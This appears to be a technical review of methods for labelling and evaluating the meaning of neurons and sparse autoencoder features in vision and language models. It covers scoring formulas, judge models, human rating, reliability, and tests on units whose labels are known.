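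error = Σₘ |x − (b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)|²

In the example, suppose "dog" is on the shortest list and "beagle" is not. If the dog feature doesn't fire on the beagle, the shortest list leaves a squared error of 2. If it does fire, the error is only 1, so training favors keeping it active on beagles. The nested autoencoders had much less absorption than ordinary ones, although they rebuilt the activations somewhat less accurately. Their early features tend to be general and their later ones specific.

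A feature hierarchy can be built by calling one feature the parent of another if it fires wherever the other does. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that the unit such a hierarchy assigns to a concept may not represent that concept. In one case, several units overlapped on a set of farming terms, but the single unit assigned to this concept responds to everyday German, French, Spanish and Portuguese nouns. A unit that fires on very many tokens will fire wherever many rare units do, whatever those units mean. The paper recommends reporting the size of the broader unit along with any such hierarchy.

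Ordinary neurons may also become more specific when a network has more of them. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had neurons for specific cars. Cammarata presents this as part of a working hypothesis, and the result covers only one family of vision networks. In language models, some neurons seem to split into more specific ones as the model grows, but many others stay the same or change with no clear pattern.

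If the finding holds more widely, the right label for a neuron depends partly on the size of the network, and a label from a small network should be retested before it is applied to a large one.

### Testing the neighbouring labels

A labeller can deal with most of these problems by testing the labels around the proposed one:

1. **List the neighbours.** Find the label's parent, its siblings and its children. WordNet supplies them for most objects. For a label such as "legal disclaimers", a language model can suggest broader, narrower and adjacent topics.
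2. **Collect inputs for each neighbour.** Random inputs will contain too few. A test of "beagle" needs plenty of basset hounds and other dogs, and a test of "dog" needs many breeds.
3. **Record the firing rate for each group separately.** This exposes holes like the one that absorption leaves, which an overall recall of 95% would hide.
4. **Score every candidate with the same rule.** The rule should penalize both false positives and misses, as IoU does, and the labeller should state the mix of inputs. If the parent wins, test its parent and siblings too.
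5. **Report the winner and its margin.** If the top two labels change places when the labeller draws a new sample of inputs, report both.

For the unit in the table, a labeller who had seen only the ten strongest images would start with "beagle". But the unit also fires on 66% of other hounds, so the parent label, "hound", fits much better, with an IoU of 0.64 against 0.18 for "beagle". The broader label "dog" has an IoU of 0.23 because the unit fires on only 3% of dogs that aren't hounds. The report would read "hound, IoU 0.64; next best, dog, 0.23; fires on 90% of beagles and 66% of other hounds."

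## Scoring a proposed label

Most units have no known correct label, so researchers score a label by how well it predicts the unit's activations on inputs the labeller hasn't seen. Oikarinen and colleagues put 19 earlier studies into one framework and found that nearly every such score compares two lists. The first holds the unit's activation on each input, and the second records whether each input fits the label. Suppose a unit is shown photographs of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires only on the first three. The first list is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The second is 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 for the label "dog" and 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for "pet", which matches the first list exactly.

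Producing the first list only requires running the network. The second takes more work because a person or a model must judge whether each input fits the label. Scoring methods differ mainly in who or what makes that judgment and in the formula that compares the lists.

### Language models as judges

The simulation score is slow because it needs a predicted activation for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five alternatives. Sparse autoencoder features are inactive on nearly all text, so the paper mainly tests whether a label predicts when the feature fires, rather than how strongly. Four of the five scores do this using a mix of passages that activate the feature and passages that don't.

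- In detection, a language model reads the label and five shuffled passages, and answers 1 or 0 for each. The score is the share of correct answers.
- In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In some passages the marks are on the wrong tokens.
- Surprisal uses a model trained only to continue text. It measures how much more probable a passage becomes when the label comes before it, compared with the dummy label "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the chance that this gain is larger for a random firing passage than for a random silent one (the AUC).
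- Embedding uses a small model that turns the label and each passage into lists of numbers. The score is again an AUC, with the similarity between label and passage in place of the gain.
- Intervention tests the output side. Researchers change the feature's activation while the network writes, and a judge model estimates how probable the label is given the resulting text.

The intervention score is a difference between two averages:

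S = average of log p(label | changed text) − average of log p(label | normal text)

If a feature makes the network write about reputation, "reputation" becomes a more probable label after an intervention on that feature. A strong enough intervention can make the output nearly the same whatever the prompt, which makes it trivial to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions that shift the network's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

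The table gives the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each and the rank correlation of each score with two others. A rank correlation of 1 means two scores put the labels in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Score | Cost | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
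| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not estimated | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 1 | 0.60 |

The costs assume Llama 3.1 70B is the judge for every method except embedding. Simulation costs less if the judge predicts the activations for all tokens at once, but this requires token probabilities that the providers of the best commercial models don't release.

Fuzzing and simulation agree well because both test whether the label picks out the right tokens. Detection tests whether it picks out the right passages, and a label can do well on one kind of test but poorly on the other. One feature's label was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a note about formal tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could see that a marked "is" fits the description, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs turn up in almost any passage.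 Fuzzing and simulation can still disagree. A label for web links that contain query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the fuzzing judge only had to tell links from other text, while the simulator had to predict which part of the link activates the feature.

Human raters compared each of 81 labels with at least five passages and chose one of four options, from "not related" to a full description of the activation. These options make sense only for passages on which the feature fires, so the ratings probably couldn't show when a label also fits a lot of text on which the feature is inactive.

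Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Some features with poor input-side labels had easily described effects on the output, so a low score on the first four tests doesn't mean that a feature has no describable role.

### Generating inputs from the label

For vision networks, an image generator can supply the inputs that fit a label, so nobody has to search for them or annotate them. Kopf and colleagues built an evaluation method, CoSy, on this idea:

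1. Have the generator draw the label. Their experiments used 50 pictures for each one.
2. Run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and record the unit's average activation on each.
3. Compare the two groups of activations.

They make the comparison in two ways. One is the AUC, here for generated pictures against control photographs. The other, the mean activation difference (MAD), also reflects the size of the gap:

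MAD = (mean on generated pictures − mean on controls) / standard deviation on controls

Suppose the activations are 1.5, 3 and 4.5 on three generated pictures and 0, 1, 1 and 2 on four controls. The means are 3 and 1, and the controls have a standard deviation of 0.82, so the MAD is (3 − 1) / 0.82 ≈ 2.4.

Kopf and colleagues checked that the scores separate correct labels from random ones, using 50 class neurons in each of four image classifiers. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the correct class and between 0.44 and 0.49 for a random class. The classifiers responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. The check didn't include labels that were nearly right, and random classes are easy to reject.

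On 50 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the average AUC was 0.96 for INVERT's labels, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect's and 0.44 for MILAN's. INVERT had an advantage on AUC because it chooses labels to maximize it. CLIP-Dissect did better on MAD (4.98 against 4.62). MILAN's labels included "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which a generator can't draw reliably. A low CoSy score can therefore come from the generator as well as the label, although Kopf and colleagues argue that the problem also reflects how little such labels describe.

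### Formulas that miss labels of the wrong breadth

The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of judge. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 formulas with two sanity checks that alter the list of inputs marked as fitting the label. The Missing Labels Test starts from a label that fits the unit well and randomly removes half of the marked inputs, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test marks random additional inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. A formula passes if, for more than 90% of units, its score drops in both tests by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a low threshold.

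Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs, always with an activation of 1. One label fits exactly those 10 inputs, a narrower label fits only 5 of them, and a broader label fits all 10 plus 10 others.

| Formula | Exact label | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
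| AUC, as in INVERT and CoSy | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| Difference in mean activation | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree. It barely changes when a label is too narrow or too broad, because both lists consist almost entirely of zeros. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on inputs where the unit fires and the accuracy on inputs where it is silent. It drops for the narrow label but barely changes for the broad one, whose 10 errors are a tiny fraction of the 9,990 silent inputs.

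Results on real units in vision and language models followed the same pattern. Precision, balanced accuracy and the AUC that ranks inputs by how well they fit the label failed the Extra Labels Test. Recall, the difference in mean activation and the AUC that ranks inputs by activation failed the Missing Labels Test. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names precision and recall because they treat the activation as the truth and the label as the prediction.) Accuracy failed both tests. Five formulas passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score, and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall across all cut-offs. Two others gave mixed results. One of them, the formula behind CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, passed or failed depending on its settings.

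Adding random inputs is an artificial way to broaden a label, but using real parent categories instead gave essentially the same results. The Missing Labels Test is also relevant to polysemantic units. If a unit fires on both rockets and mushrooms, the label "rocket" is too narrow, but a formula that fails this test can give that label a nearly perfect score.

A formula that passes both tests can still be unreliable in other ways. Cosine similarity passes both, but it depends on the unit's average activation, so adding a constant to every activation can distort the score.

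The result of the Extra Labels Test also depends on how researchers sample inputs. Correlation passes when they draw inputs evenly, but fails when half of the sample consists of the unit's strongest inputs, as in the simulation score. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 strong inputs and 25 random ones. In the example above, the 25 random inputs would include one of the 10 wrongly marked inputs in only about one of every 40 samples. This helps explain why labels with very high simulation scores did badly when *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested them more strictly.

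Scoring with generated inputs has the opposite bias and favors labels that are too narrow. If a unit fires on all dogs and the proposed label is "poodle", generated poodles will activate it strongly and the score will be high. The control photographs may include other poodles that are counted as not fitting the label, so researchers choose formulas that tolerate missing image labels. Those formulas also tolerate proposed labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating recall with generated inputs, estimating precision with a judge who looks at the unit's real firings, and combining the two in an F1 score.

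### Rare concepts

Most of these failures occur because units rarely fire. Nearly all the formulas detect the extra labels when a unit fires on more than 10% of inputs. Most sparse autoencoder features fire far less often, so even a very good judge produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a concept occurs in 1 passage in 1,000, and a judge is right about 95% of the passages that contain it and 95% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, 100 contain the concept, and the judge flags 95 of them. The judge also flags 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995. Only about 2% of the 5,090 flagged passages contain the concept.

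On a test with 100 firing passages and 100 random silent ones, the same judge flags 95 correctly and 5 wrongly, so 95% of the flags are right. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* used this balanced design for detection, so its detection score is a balanced accuracy. A score of 0.95 would be excellent on such a test, but it would be poor evidence that someone could use the label to find where the feature fires in ordinary text.

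If the judge were right about 99% of the passages without the concept, 9% of its flags would be correct. If it were right about 99.9% of them, 49% of its flags would be correct. A test with 100 silent passages would hardly distinguish these two judges, because the first would make no mistakes in about 37% of tests and the second in about 90%. Testing a label for a rare feature therefore takes thousands of silent passages, or a smaller number chosen to resemble the firing ones. Similar passages make the test harder, and the paper cites earlier work in which many labels failed to distinguish features with similar directions.

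### People as judges

Human judges make more mistakes than the hypothetical judge above. In most earlier studies, raters looked at a unit's strongest inputs and said whether the label fitted them. This measures precision at the top of the range and can't reveal a label that is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead estimated the correlation between label and activation over the whole ImageNet validation set. Paying three people to check every photograph would have cost about $600 per label.

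They first used importance sampling to reduce the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 30. Random photographs rarely contain the concept, so a small random sample is nearly useless. The team used SigLIP, a model that matches images and text much as CLIP does, to guess which photographs fit the label. They then showed raters mostly the photographs whose guess or activation would affect the correlation most. To correct for this bias, they gave less weight to photographs that were more likely to appear than under random sampling, so the answer for a photograph 20 times as likely to appear counted one twentieth as much.

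The other saving came from pooling the answers better. On photographs with known contents, raters on Amazon's crowdsourcing site were wrong 13% of the time. The team used Bayes' rule to combine their answers with a prior, an initial estimate of the chance that the concept is present. If the prior is 1% and two raters both say that a photograph shows a lizard, the probability is

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

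A majority vote would have counted the lizard as present. If SigLIP's estimate, used as the prior, had been 50%, the same two answers would have raised the probability to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimate as the prior cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

Together, the two changes cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. For that sum, the team had two people rate 90 photographs for each of 1,000 labels. Five methods had written these labels for 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. In a pilot on five neurons with clear concepts, this amount of rating gave estimates that were off by about 12% on average with SigLIP's prior and 16% with a fixed prior.

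Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, 0.19, even though the study limited it to one concept per neuron. CLIP-Dissect followed with 0.16, and MAIA, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect tied at 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues say Linear Explanations did best because it fits a neuron's whole activation range. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which rely most on language models, often gave labels that were too specific, and the quality of their labels varied more from neuron to neuron.

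SigLIP may have helped Linear Explanations win, because this version of the method chooses its concepts using SigLIP, which also guided the sampling and supplied one of the priors. Linear Explanations still came first on both networks with the fixed prior, but on one of them its lead over CLIP-Dissect (0.15 to 0.12) was not much larger than the uncertainty of about 0.02 in each score. The study covered only late layers of networks trained on ImageNet, and its use of non-expert raters favours simple labels.

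All five averages are low. A correlation of 0.19 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations, though rater errors probably lowered the correlation. In an automated version of the test, allowing a weighted sum of concepts raised the score of Linear Explanations from 0.30 to 0.35 on one network. Many neurons in these layers either have no good one-concept label or have one that none of the five methods could find.

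### Scoring the same feature twice

A score is more useful if a second test gives roughly the same answer. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the features of sparse autoencoders repeatedly and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

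An ICC near 1 means that each feature keeps its score from one test to the next. An ICC near 0 means that nearly all the variation comes from the testing. By convention, values below 0.5 count as poor. These are the results for the larger of their two language models, Apertus-8B:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of firing passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
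| Model that writes the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable overall, but all three scores changed substantially when a new random sample of passages was drawn from the same text. Some of the variation between text collections may be genuine, since a feature can respond to one kind of text only, but this can't explain the variation between random samples of the same text. An ICC can also be low because the features differ little in quality, so a low value doesn't always mean large errors.

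On the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but individual features' scores were unstable. The ten features that scored best on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as random picks would. This matters most to researchers who use scores to pick individual features for steering or circuit tracing. The autoencoder's design accounted for at most 11% of the variation in scores, less than the test procedure did, so a small difference in scores between two papers' autoencoders may come from how each team ran its test. Comparing the text of the labels doesn't reveal the instability, because labels stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed.

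Fuzzing did badly here even when only the wording of the label changed, which is hard to reconcile with its good agreement with human raters. The two teams used different judge models and computed the score differently, and either difference could explain the conflict. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only one judge and one layer in each model and don't claim that their results hold more widely.

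### Reading a reported score

- Look at the formula first. IoU, F1, AUPRC and correlation over evenly sampled inputs all drop when a label is too broad or too narrow. If the paper reports only precision, recall, AUC or mean activation, look for a second score with the opposite weakness.
- Find out how many silent inputs the test included and whether any were near misses. Then estimate how often the unit fires in ordinary data and work out what share of the label's positive predictions would be right.
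- Check that the firing inputs cover the whole activation range and that the labeller hadn't already seen them.
- Compare the score with what a random label gets. For detection that is about 0.5, so a score of 0.75 is only halfway from guessing to perfection.
- Count the units that the researchers left out. When van der Ben and colleagues required exactly ten firing passages for each feature, they lost 51% of the features they had sampled from the larger model.
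- Look for the name and size of the text or image collection, the models that wrote and judged the labels, and the number of random draws. With a single draw, an average over many units may be sound while the score of any one unit is not.
- If the label is meant to guide changes to the network, look for a test of the unit's effect on the output, such as an intervention score.

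## Testing the method on units whose correct label is known

A label can predict a unit's activations fairly well and still be wrong, and for most units nobody can tell because the correct label is unknown. When it is known, a researcher can hide it, run the labelling method, and compare the two labels. In this test, which is label recovery in the strict sense, the method may use the probe inputs and the unit's activations, but nothing that reveals the correct label, such as the class names attached to probe photographs.

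### Output neurons of a classifier

Each output neuron of an image classifier has a known label, the name of its class. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect, which picks the word on a list that best matches a unit's activations, on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When the list was the 1,000 class names, the method returned the correct name for 95% of the neurons, compared with about 0.1% expected from random guessing.

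The list makes this test much easier, because the right answer is always one of the options. Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with probe images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still named 46% of the neurons correctly, including 46 of the 118 for dog breeds and 22 of the 59 for bird species. It identified the neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably the neuron activates slightly more on pictures that CLIP rates as slightly more heron-like, and this is enough to pick out one name from 1,000. A person who saw the same pictures without the list would be very unlikely to come up with "little blue heron".

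A method that chooses labels from a list can't return the true name if the list doesn't include it. For those cases, Oikarinen and Weng measured how close each label was in meaning to the class name by comparing the embeddings of the two phrases, using two text encoders. Identical phrases have a similarity of 1.

| Method | Source of the labels | Similarity (CLIP encoder) | Similarity (mpnet encoder) |
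|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden concepts | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| MILAN | free text | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden concepts | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect | the 1,000 class names | 0.99 | 0.97 |

These similarities are hard to interpret as measures of label quality. MILAN scores higher than Network Dissection under one encoder and lower under the other, and a set of labels that can't contain most of the right answers still scores 0.69 under the CLIP encoder. Under both encoders, CLIP-Dissect scores highest, and its score is much lower when it no longer has the class names to choose from.

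Oikarinen and Weng ran a second test on a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Broden includes 267 of those class names, so Network Dissection could give the exact label for those classes. CLIP-Dissect got 58% of the 267 right and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection used Broden's hand-made annotations. Network Dissection is poorly suited to output neurons because they produce one number per image instead of a grid of activations, so it has no outline to compare with a concept's.

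Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, tested a method that labels neurons in free text. It collects the 50 images that activate a neuron most strongly, keeps the 36 that resemble each other most, shrinks them into one grid, and asks GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, what they have in common. Hoang, Vu and Thai counted the result as an interpretable concept for 99 of the first 100 output neurons of a ResNet-50, compared with 11 for FALCON, the older method that removes words shared with lookalike images.

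Neither number is a count of correct names. FALCON labels only units that pass its own screening, so its 11 mostly reflects how often it declined to answer. And the 99 includes labels that are a long way from the class name, as the first ten neurons show:

| Class | Label | Relation to the class |
|---|---|---|
| tench | people holding fish | a common setting |
| goldfish | goldfish | exact |
| great white shark | sharks | broader |
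| tiger shark | sharks | broader |
| hammerhead | sharks | broader |
| electric ray | spotted creatures | a trait of many animals |
| stingray | stingrays | exact |
| cock | red combs on chickens | a part |
| hen | chickens | broader |
| ostrich | flightless birds with long necks | broader |

Two of the ten labels the method produced are exact, five are correct but too broad, and three name only a related concept. The method's success rate is therefore 20% if only exact labels count, 70% if broader ones also count, and 100% if related concepts count too. Hoang and colleagues use the last, most generous rule.

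"People holding fish" may describe the tench neuron better than "tench" does. Many of ImageNet's tench photographs show an angler holding the fish, so the network could have learned to rely on the hands. A strict test that accepts only the class name would then reject a label that correctly describes what the neuron learned. A researcher can check which label fits better by showing the network a tench in a pond and an angler holding some other fish.

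### Rules for marking the answers

Two teams can run the same method on the same units and report very different success rates, so the marking rules should be settled before anyone looks at the results. A workable protocol goes like this:

1. Write down the correct label for each unit, along with its synonyms, its parent and its siblings. WordNet supplies these for ImageNet's classes. "Orca" should count as correct for "killer whale", and a plural should count too.
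2. Set some units aside for tuning the method and leave them out of the result. Oikarinen and Weng chose the settings of one of their matching functions by how well it labelled the same ResNet-50 output neurons on which they report its accuracy of 87%, so that figure is probably a little high.
3. Check whether the true name is on the method's list. If it is, report the share of exact matches and the length of the list. If it isn't, or if the method writes free text, have people who don't know which method wrote a label judge it against the answer.
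4. Sort the answers into exact, too broad, too narrow, sibling, unrelated and no answer, and publish all six counts.
5. Decide how much a parent is worth and how far up the hierarchy the credit extends. "Shark" for a hammerhead neuron is one thing, and "animal" is another.
6. Give a sibling no credit. "Dog" is true of a beagle neuron, but "basset hound" is false. One of the labels from Hoang and colleagues is "spiders" for the harvestman neuron, and a harvestman is an arachnid but not a spider. FALCON's three words for that neuron were "people", "person" and "harvestman".
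7. Work out what a method that ignored the activations would score under the same rules.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a method labels 100 output neurons and gets 60 exactly right, 25 one level too general (the parent category) and 15 wrong. It scores 60% if only exact answers count, 85% if a parent category earns full credit, and 72.5% if it earns half. All three scores are valid. A second method with 70 exact answers and 30 wrong ones would score 70% under every rule, so it would beat the first method only when parent categories earn no credit.

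The rule also changes the score expected by chance. With 1,000 names to choose from, a random guess is exactly right 0.1% of the time. But if "dog" earns full credit for any breed, always answering "dog" scores 11.8%, because 118 of the 1,000 neurons are for dog breeds. Hoang and colleagues tested neurons from ImageNet's first 100 classes, which are all animals. If the rule accepted any true ancestor, always answering "animal" would get a perfect score on those neurons.

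A test on 100 units gives only a rough estimate of a method's accuracy. If the method labels 60 correctly, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

Sibling errors are the easiest to miss when the correct label isn't known, because most test images are too different to expose them. Hoang and colleagues give the example of a golden retriever neuron wrongly labelled "pembroke", a breed of corgi. If the comparison images show other kinds of animal, the neuron will fire more on corgis than on those animals, and the wrong label will score well. So they had a language model name a label's parent and then five siblings, and an image generator draw 50 pictures of the labelled concept and 50 of the siblings. They calculated the score from these two groups of pictures in the same way as an AUC. A hidden unit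 labelled "nfl team merchandise", with tennis merchandise among the siblings, scored 0.984. The language model sometimes chose poor siblings, such as "rectangles" for "lines". A label that is too broad could also still pass, since a hammerhead neuron probably fires more on sharks in general than on rays.

### Testing the scores on the same neurons

Units with known labels can also show which scoring formulas to trust on other units. Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons and other units with known concepts from five vision and language models, paired every unit with every candidate label, and scored all the pairs with each formula. A good formula should rank the correct pairs above the incorrect ones, so they summarized each ranking with a number that is 1 if it does this perfectly and close to 0 if the order is random. They tuned each formula on 5% of the units and tested it on the rest.

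Correlation had the highest average, 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and AUPRC at 0.84. IoU and F1 tied at 0.81 because they always rank pairs in the same order. Correlation scored only 0.66 when computed on a mixture of a unit's strongest inputs and random ones, as in the simulation score.

Recall (which Oikarinen and colleagues call precision) is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the unit fires. It scored 0.80, almost the same as IoU, although it doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow. This is probably because most of the wrong candidates were unrelated concepts, such as "teapot" for a beagle neuron, which nearly any formula can reject. A harder test would add the parents, children and siblings of each correct label to the candidates.

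### Functions built around a known answer

Classifiers offer only the concepts that somebody trained them to recognise. To get a wider range, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, wrote more than 2,000 small functions that resemble parts of a network. The labeller can run a function on any input and read the output, but can't look inside. There are four kinds:

- Numeric functions, such as a sine wave or a straight line. Some have added noise, and some return random values within a certain interval.
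- String functions, such as one that reverses a word and then replaces a letter.
- Entity functions, which imitate a neuron with a concept. Each takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how closely it relates to a hidden topic, such as plants and botany. There are 140 with one topic and 60 that respond to either of two, like a polysemantic neuron.
- Relation functions, such as one that returns a country's capital, except that for countries in Asia it returns "undefined".

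The entity functions use a language model, Vicuna-13B, to score whether a word belongs to the topic, so the known labels are only as accurate as Vicuna's scores. Schwettmann and colleagues checked the scores with words that people had chosen for each topic. Vicuna gave these words an average score of 0.85, and gave words chosen for other topics 0.08.

They graded the answers in two ways. For numeric and string functions, the labeller also wrote code, which they ran against the real function. A string function counted as solved if the outputs agreed exactly on a set of ten test inputs. For a numeric function f and the labeller's version g, the error had to be small relative to the size of f:

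average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)² < 0.1

A judge model read each written description and chose which of three examples came from the function it described. The other two came from different functions, so guessing is right a third of the time.

The main labeller was an agent that chose its own inputs, looked at the outputs and revised its guess. Schwettmann and colleagues also tried giving a model ten example words with their outputs, two related to the function and eight not, and no chance to experiment. Of the four language models they used, GPT-4 did best:

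| Functions | Grade | Agent alone | Ten examples only | Agent with ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | code | 33% | – | – |
| String | code | 23% | – | – |
| String | choice of three | 82% | – | – |
| Entity | choice of three | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Relation | choice of three | 78% | 74% | 92% |

On string functions, GPT-4's descriptions succeeded 82% of the time when used to pick the function's example out of three, but 23% of the time when used to reproduce its output letter by letter. A vague description is usually enough for the first test but not the second. Llama 2, the weakest model, scored 33% on the three-way test, no better than guessing, and often made up the function's outputs without running it.

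The code grade can also be too lenient. One numeric function is 9.7 for low inputs and 0.7 for high ones, and drops steeply just before 6. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, so its results included the drop, but it wrote that the drop happens between −6 and 0. Its code still passes, with an error of about 0.04 by the formula above, because it is wrong on only about a dozen of the 257 whole numbers in the full range.

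Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to miss small exceptions, such as an interval where a function returns noise. It also missed very specific topics, because it began with everyday words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which get no response from a function about arachnids or *The New York Times*. The ten examples solved that problem, but the people who wrote them knew the topic. A real unit comes with no such hints, and its probe set may not contain the right inputs. The models tested are from 2023, and current agents would probably fail less often.

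In one of the agent's better runs, GPT-4 found a nearly correct label for a function whose hidden topic was road transport. It first tried six ordinary words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. It then tried "bicycle" (0.41), "airplane" (0.001), "bus" (0.98), "boat" (0.0004) and "train" (0.13), and concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This label is slightly too broad because it includes trains, and "train" had scored low.

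A similar test of MAIA used 85 artificial vision neurons, but its grading can't show how often a label was correct. Judges only chose the better of two labels, so a bad label could win against a worse one. They preferred MAIA's labels to those of human researchers 53% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* tests an agent on 130 artificial image recognisers, each with a deliberate flaw. Each recogniser combines an object detector with a second detector for some attribute. For example, a bird recogniser might give its full score only if the bird is on a beach, and a reduced score otherwise. The agent has to find the attribute. The 18 types of attribute include colours, materials and backgrounds. Some are deliberately unnatural, such as a suit recogniser that prefers suits worn by women, so that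 the agent can't succeed by guessing a likely bias. After each conclusion, the agent generates pictures with and without the attribute, and it starts again if the scores for the two sets are too similar. In one run, this led it to change its answer for teddy bears from "educational settings" to "child interaction". Its answers improved with these extra rounds.

Researchers have also used known answers to test whether sparse autoencoders find the right units, a step that comes before labeling. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions and checks how closely the autoencoder's features match them. These directions are random and have no correct labels, so a good result is not evidence about the accuracy of labels.

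### Curve detectors checked by hand

All of these labels are known because somebody chose them in advance. By contrast, nobody trained the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, to detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in a middle layer, each of which responds most strongly to curves facing a particular way. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months for them to become confident of the label.

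They split the label into four claims: that curves themselves make the neurons fire, and not something that tends to appear with curves; that the neurons respond to many sorts of curve; that they have no second meaning; and that together they cover every orientation. No single experiment could establish all four, so they combined several, mostly on one neuron:

- They had a program adjust an image until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they pushed the program towards variety.
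- They looked at photographs from the whole activation range. The strongest activations came from clear curves, weaker ones from flawed curves, and the most negative totals from curves turned by more than 45 degrees.
- They traced which neurons in the previous layer had made the neuron fire. Many of its top images were clocks, which could have suggested the label "clock", but the tracing pointed to the curved edges.
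- Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. These groups matched different ranges of activation.
- They rotated photographs and watched the response fade as one neuron's preferred angle passed and rise in the next neuron.
- They drew artificial curves of every orientation and radius. Some simple drawings activated a neuron 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference.
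- They drew sharp corners, in case the neurons responded to any shape at the right angle. The response was weaker and grew as the corner became rounder.

The artificial curves and corners are the most useful evidence for label recovery because the experimenter knows exactly what each drawing contains and can vary one property at a time. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers also wrote the weights of artificial curve neurons by hand, and these neurons responded to the drawings much as the real ones do.

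The hand-sorting produced the weakest result. The neuron fired in only 11% of cases and seldom strongly, and most of the images Cammarata classed as curves barely activated it. When each image is weighted by how much it activated the neuron, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. The team attributes the rest to sorting mistakes and noise, and the tracing did reveal faint curves in many of the images Cammarata had marked as having none. Still, 45% is a lot to attribute to error, and the label is convincing because of the artificial drawings.

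Existing labelling methods did poorly when checked against these known labels. Network Dissection weakly matched many of the apparent curve detectors in this layer to objects. It labelled another unit "cat", although that unit seems to detect whiskers that point left.

The claim that the ten neurons cover every orientation was only partly true. They leave two large gaps, and other neurons that respond to two different orientations help fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested their features with the same artificial curves. Some features matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. Because the curves came from the earlier study, Gorton could check the label "curve facing this way" on a new feature without repeating months of work.

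Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton trained new autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the double feature grew weaker and the two single ones grew stronger, which suggests that the double feature was a flaw in the autoencoder. Gorton calls this a very early report, and it presents selected examples instead of a systematic count. If the result holds, "curves at two angles" is a correct label for the neuron, and the two single features have simpler labels.

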